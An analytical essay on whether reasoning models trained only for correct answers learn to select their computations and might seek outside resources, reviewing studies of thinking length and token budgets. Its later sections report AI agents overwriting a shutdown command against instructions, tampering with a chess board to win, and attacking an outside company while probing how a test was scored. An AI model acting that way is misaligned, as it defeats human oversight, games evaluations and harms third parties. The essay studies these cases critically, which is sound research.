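A language model without tools is a modest kind of oracle, since it takes in text and can only produce text. Current systems of this kind provide evidence on three questions: whether training for correct answers teaches a system to choose its computations, whether developers have added outside actions because these improve the answers, and whether the systems try to get resources that nobody gave them. The evidence is fairly good on the first question but much thinner on the other two.

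### Training on nothing but the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, often totalling thousands of tokens, before it gives its answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one. These steps are therefore a series of computational actions, and giving the answer is the decision to stop.

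*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded almost entirely for correct answers. They started with a model that had learned to predict text and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and the better-rewarded ones become more likely. R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question in mathematics, programming or logic, and a program rewarded correct final answers and a required layout. No reward depended on how the model reasoned or for how long.

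Training scores each response against the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r* is the response's own reward. Suppose all 16 responses have the right layout but only four have the right answer. If we count 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the whole text of the correct responses more likely, including any false starts and re-checks. Nobody has to work out which steps helped, because over many questions the steps that tend to lead to correct answers become more common.

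R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its responses grew steadily longer. It increasingly checked its own work and explored alternative solutions, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. In one example, an intermediate version is solving √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x* when it breaks off in the middle of the algebra and starts again. (It then repeats the same first step.)

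Reinforcement learning may have selected these habits rather than created them. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the original model's training data already contained a great deal of reasoning, including answers from OpenAI's models that other people had posted online. Still, no designer decided when R1-Zero should re-check an equation.

The scoring rule also helps explain a common fault, overthinking simple questions. A correct response of 200 tokens gets the same reward as a correct response of 5,000, so the training doesn't penalize extra computation. If all 16 responses are correct, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from that question about being brief. The finished product, R1, had further training with other rewards. It uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, but its developers still observed it overthinking simple questions.

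### Learning which step to take

If training on answers mainly teaches selection, most of a reasoning model's advantage should come from using familiar steps at the right moments. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. The researchers sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's thinking into 5 to 15 types of step. Then they let the base model write, and wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, they used the reasoning model's internal activity to pick a type of step and nudged the base model towards it.

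For four models trained by reinforcement learning, nudging only about 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy between base and reasoning models. The largest base model solved 69.5% of a set of school-level problems by itself and 95.5% with the nudges, while its reasoning counterpart solved 97.2%. In two of the model pairs, picking the type of step at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. For models that had learned to reason by copying another model's worked solutions, the method recovered only 11% of the difference.

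Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform. This skill is close to the librarian's skill in deciding which source to consult next. The finding is the best evidence here that training for accuracy produces some selection of computations, though it comes mostly from mathematics. The reasoning model also ran throughout and made the choices, so the short list of step types doesn't show that choosing among them is simple.

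In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) looked for a more deliberate kind of choice. Their puzzles resemble a panel of switches, two of which control a lamp by a known rule. The model has to identify those two from a record of trials. It can check each pair of switches against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs inconsistent with each.

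Crossing out pairs helps more under some rules than others. Sixteen switches form 120 pairs. Suppose the lamp lights in a trial with eight switches on. If the rule is that both switches in the pair must be on, 28 pairs remain. If exactly one must be on, 64 remain.

The models mostly tested pairs when there were few switches and turned to crossing out as the number grew. They made this change less often under the "exactly one" rule, and one family of models almost never made it. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that models weigh the benefit of a method against the effort it needs, even when they aren't rewarded for saving effort.

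That is a possible explanation, but models without reinforcement learning for long reasoning also changed methods. They might all have learned the pattern from text written by people who solve such puzzles sensibly. The number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction also gave a fairly weak fit to the models' choices (pseudo-*R*² of 0.16, where higher values mean a better fit). The experiment shows that the choice of method depends on the problem, but it doesn't show that the models estimate what each method would gain.

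### Putting a price on thinking

Developers can reward a model for using less computation. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model to decide at its first token whether to think. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus, δ, for skipping the thinking. The training therefore favours skipping only when thinking would improve the chance of a correct answer by less than δ.

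Suppose δ is 0.05 and the model solves an easy kind of problem 95% of the time with thinking and 93% without. Skipping thinking then gets an average reward of 0.98 (0.93 + δ) and thinking gets 0.95, so training favours skipping. On a harder kind of problem, which the model solves 60% of the time with thinking and 30% without, training favours thinking. The gain in accuracy from thinking, minus δ, is the one-step value of computation from the theory of metareasoning.

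The trained model gave shorter responses than the original and was slightly more accurate on all three mathematics tests:

| Test | Original, always thinking | Original, never thinking | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level problems (GSM8K) | 79.0%, 978 tokens | 69.8%, 280 tokens | 83.1%, about 480 tokens |
| Harder school competition problems (MATH500) | 80.6%, 4,887 tokens | 67.2%, 658 tokens | 82.0%, about 1,780 tokens |
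| AIME 2024 | 29.4%, 12,073 tokens | 14.0%, 2,190 tokens | 31.0%, about 6,680 tokens |

On average, responses became 53% shorter and accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points. The 1.6-point gain on the AIME means little by itself, because the test has only 30 problems and the gain is about half a problem. The reduction in length is far too large to dismiss in this way.

The model couldn't have learned this choice unaided. At the start it almost never skipped its thinking, so there were no attempts without thinking for training to reward. Zhang and colleagues solved this by forcing half of the training responses to begin without any thinking. Training likewise can't reward outside actions that a system never tries.

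Penalizing long reasoning can also reduce accuracy if the penalty starts too early. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes models trained to make decisions, with a penalty on reasoning past a set length. Starting the penalty at 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning, and accuracy was 52.9% on a set of decisions that need a lot of computation. Without a penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but the reasoning was 40% longer and about a third of the attempts hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing. The developers chose a threshold of 3,072 tokens.

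### Spending the budget badly

Deciding how long to think about one question is easier than dividing effort among several. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each exam had one token budget for all its questions and showed how many points each was worth. To do well, a model had to estimate which questions would earn the most points for the tokens they needed, and give up on a question when it was going badly.

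The models mostly worked through the exams from top to bottom. On the 20-question exams, later questions tended to get fewer tokens (correlation −0.48), and the points a question was worth were only weakly related to the tokens spent on it (correlation +0.11). The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones.

Fan and colleagues also gave each model every question separately, with a much larger budget, to see which ones it could solve and how many tokens it used. In one set of ten-question exams, the models chose the questions worth the most points per token no more often than they would have by chance. They used 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the larger budget. On the longest exams, all seven models would have scored higher, by an average of five percentage points, if they had solved each question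 separately with an equal share of the tokens. Telling the models to plan made them divide their effort more evenly, but the questions' point values still had little effect on how they divided it.

Models spent more tokens on harder questions, at least when the exam was short. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a reaction, since a model that has begun a hard question keeps going. An agent in the full sense of premise 3 would check whether spending its next thousand tokens on another question might improve its score more.

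More computation can make an answer worse. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach a correct answer early but end with a wrong one. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of metareasoning.

More training may correct some of this. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes teaching models to predict how much reasoning a problem will need and to decide beforehand whether it is worth attempting. Another approach is to have a separate part of the system choose the work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent of this kind with three leading models on four benchmarks. At the main budgets, the agent did better than the same models under ordinary control in every matched comparison. The poor exam results therefore come from models that nobody had trained for such exams, and they don't show the limit of what developers could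 build.

### From text to search and code

A model that can't look things up has no good way to find a fact it never learned. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems but correctly answered only 30.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. More checking can repair a faulty proof, but it won't supply an obscure date the model never learned, which the model would do better to look up.

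*DeepSeek-R1* lists as a limitation that R1 could not use search engines or calculators to improve its output. R1's developers expected to fix this in the next version because they thought training a model to use such tools would not be hard. They also suggested that future systems might use biological or chemical reagents to test their answers in the real world. Builders who gave an oracle this ability would be adding laboratory work to its list of computational actions to get better answers.

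Many chatbots that once only produced text can now search the web and run code. This fits Gwern's prediction that tools would become agents. DeepSeek's reasons fit it too, although one company's plans don't establish why the whole industry made the change. R1's scores suggest where search would help, but not how much, because DeepSeek had no version of R1 with search to compare. Measuring the gain would require testing the same model on the same questions with and without search.

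Developers added the tools. R1 did not connect itself to the internet to improve its poor factual answers. The change therefore supports the claim that people who want good answers will connect an oracle to the world, but not the claim that an oracle will connect itself.

Suppose developers connect a model to a search engine and train it by the method that produced R1-Zero. If four of 16 responses to a question are correct and all four include a search, training makes searches more likely, just as it made re-checking more likely. The connection meets the first of the four conditions for action outside the computer, and this training partly meets the third, a criterion that credits outside actions for helping the computation. A search request that only retrieves a page has little effect on the world, but the same training would reinforce any other available action that led to correct answers.

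### Reaching for more

More computing power helps these systems. During R1-Zero's training, researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* used more of its budget than the ordinary agents did, and kept improving at budgets where they often stopped improving.

None of these results involves a system trying to enlarge its own budget. People raised the limit for R1-Zero, and the software cut the decision models off mid-reasoning when they reached theirs. But a model that can only write text has no direct way to extend such a limit, so we learn little from these results about what it would do if it could.

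Researchers have tested more directly for behaviour of this kind in systems that can act. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of such research, explains that experimenters often measure power-seeking by whether a model escapes human control or wins by illegitimate means. It describes two cases:

- In one experiment, AI agents played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. They occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when the experimenters had told them that they could not win by normal play.
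- In another, models were working through a series of mathematics problems when an instruction told them to shut down. Some of them overwrote the shutdown command, in some cases despite an explicit instruction not to.

The chess agents cheated more when honest play was hopeless, which suggests that the cheating was not a random error. They may still have been following the instruction to win very literally. Altering the board also won them the game without giving them any resource that would have helped them think.

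The shutdown case is closer to premise 5, because a model that prevents an interruption can finish its problems. But the experimenters had given the models two instructions, to solve the problems and to shut down, and a model might have treated the first as more important. Or training might have rewarded finished work so often that the model habitually removed obstacles. The explicit instruction to shut down makes a misunderstanding less likely, but we still can't tell whether the model was protecting its ability to compute.

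A more serious case happened outside a designed experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. The agents had tools, so the case does not directly test an answer-only system, but it does show that capable agents can act against an outside organisation while pursuing a good result on an assigned task. Premise 5, however, is usually about seeking computing power or protection from interruption, not information about scoring.

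None of these studies tests the full argument on an answer-only system. A full test would have to show that a system chooses its computations by their expected contribution, and that this way of choosing leads it to seek outside resources. The studies of thinking time examine only the first part. The studies of misbehaviour use systems that can already act on the outside world, and they don't trace the misbehaviour to how those systems choose their computations.

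### A habit of thinking longer

The results on thinking time can be explained without assuming that the model has a goal. It may think longer about a hard question only out of learned habit. Training made "wait" more likely in some places and a final answer more likely in others. When someone later asks the model a question, it receives no reward and need not represent one. It writes whatever its training has made likely, and may have no more of a goal than the counter in the yes/no example.

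This reading fits much of the evidence. A model that cared about its exam score would presumably notice that some questions were worth fifteen times as many points as others. A model that valued accuracy in general, and managed its thinking to achieve it, should abandon correct answers less often. The reading also fits the finding that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, since knowing when to use a step can be a matter of recognising a familiar situation.

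But the failures are weaker evidence against goals than they first appear, because a system can pursue a goal incompetently. People who want to pass an exam also spend too long on the first question. The models in the switch puzzles did adjust their method to the problem, and the simplest habit, such as always writing more when there is more to read, wouldn't explain why the rule for the lamp mattered.

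The deflationary reading is the simpler explanation for text-only models, because nothing they have done so far requires a goal beyond giving the answer. It is less reassuring about systems with tools. If training has taught such a system to get around whatever blocks its work, that habit alone could lead it to override a shutdown command, even without any further aim.
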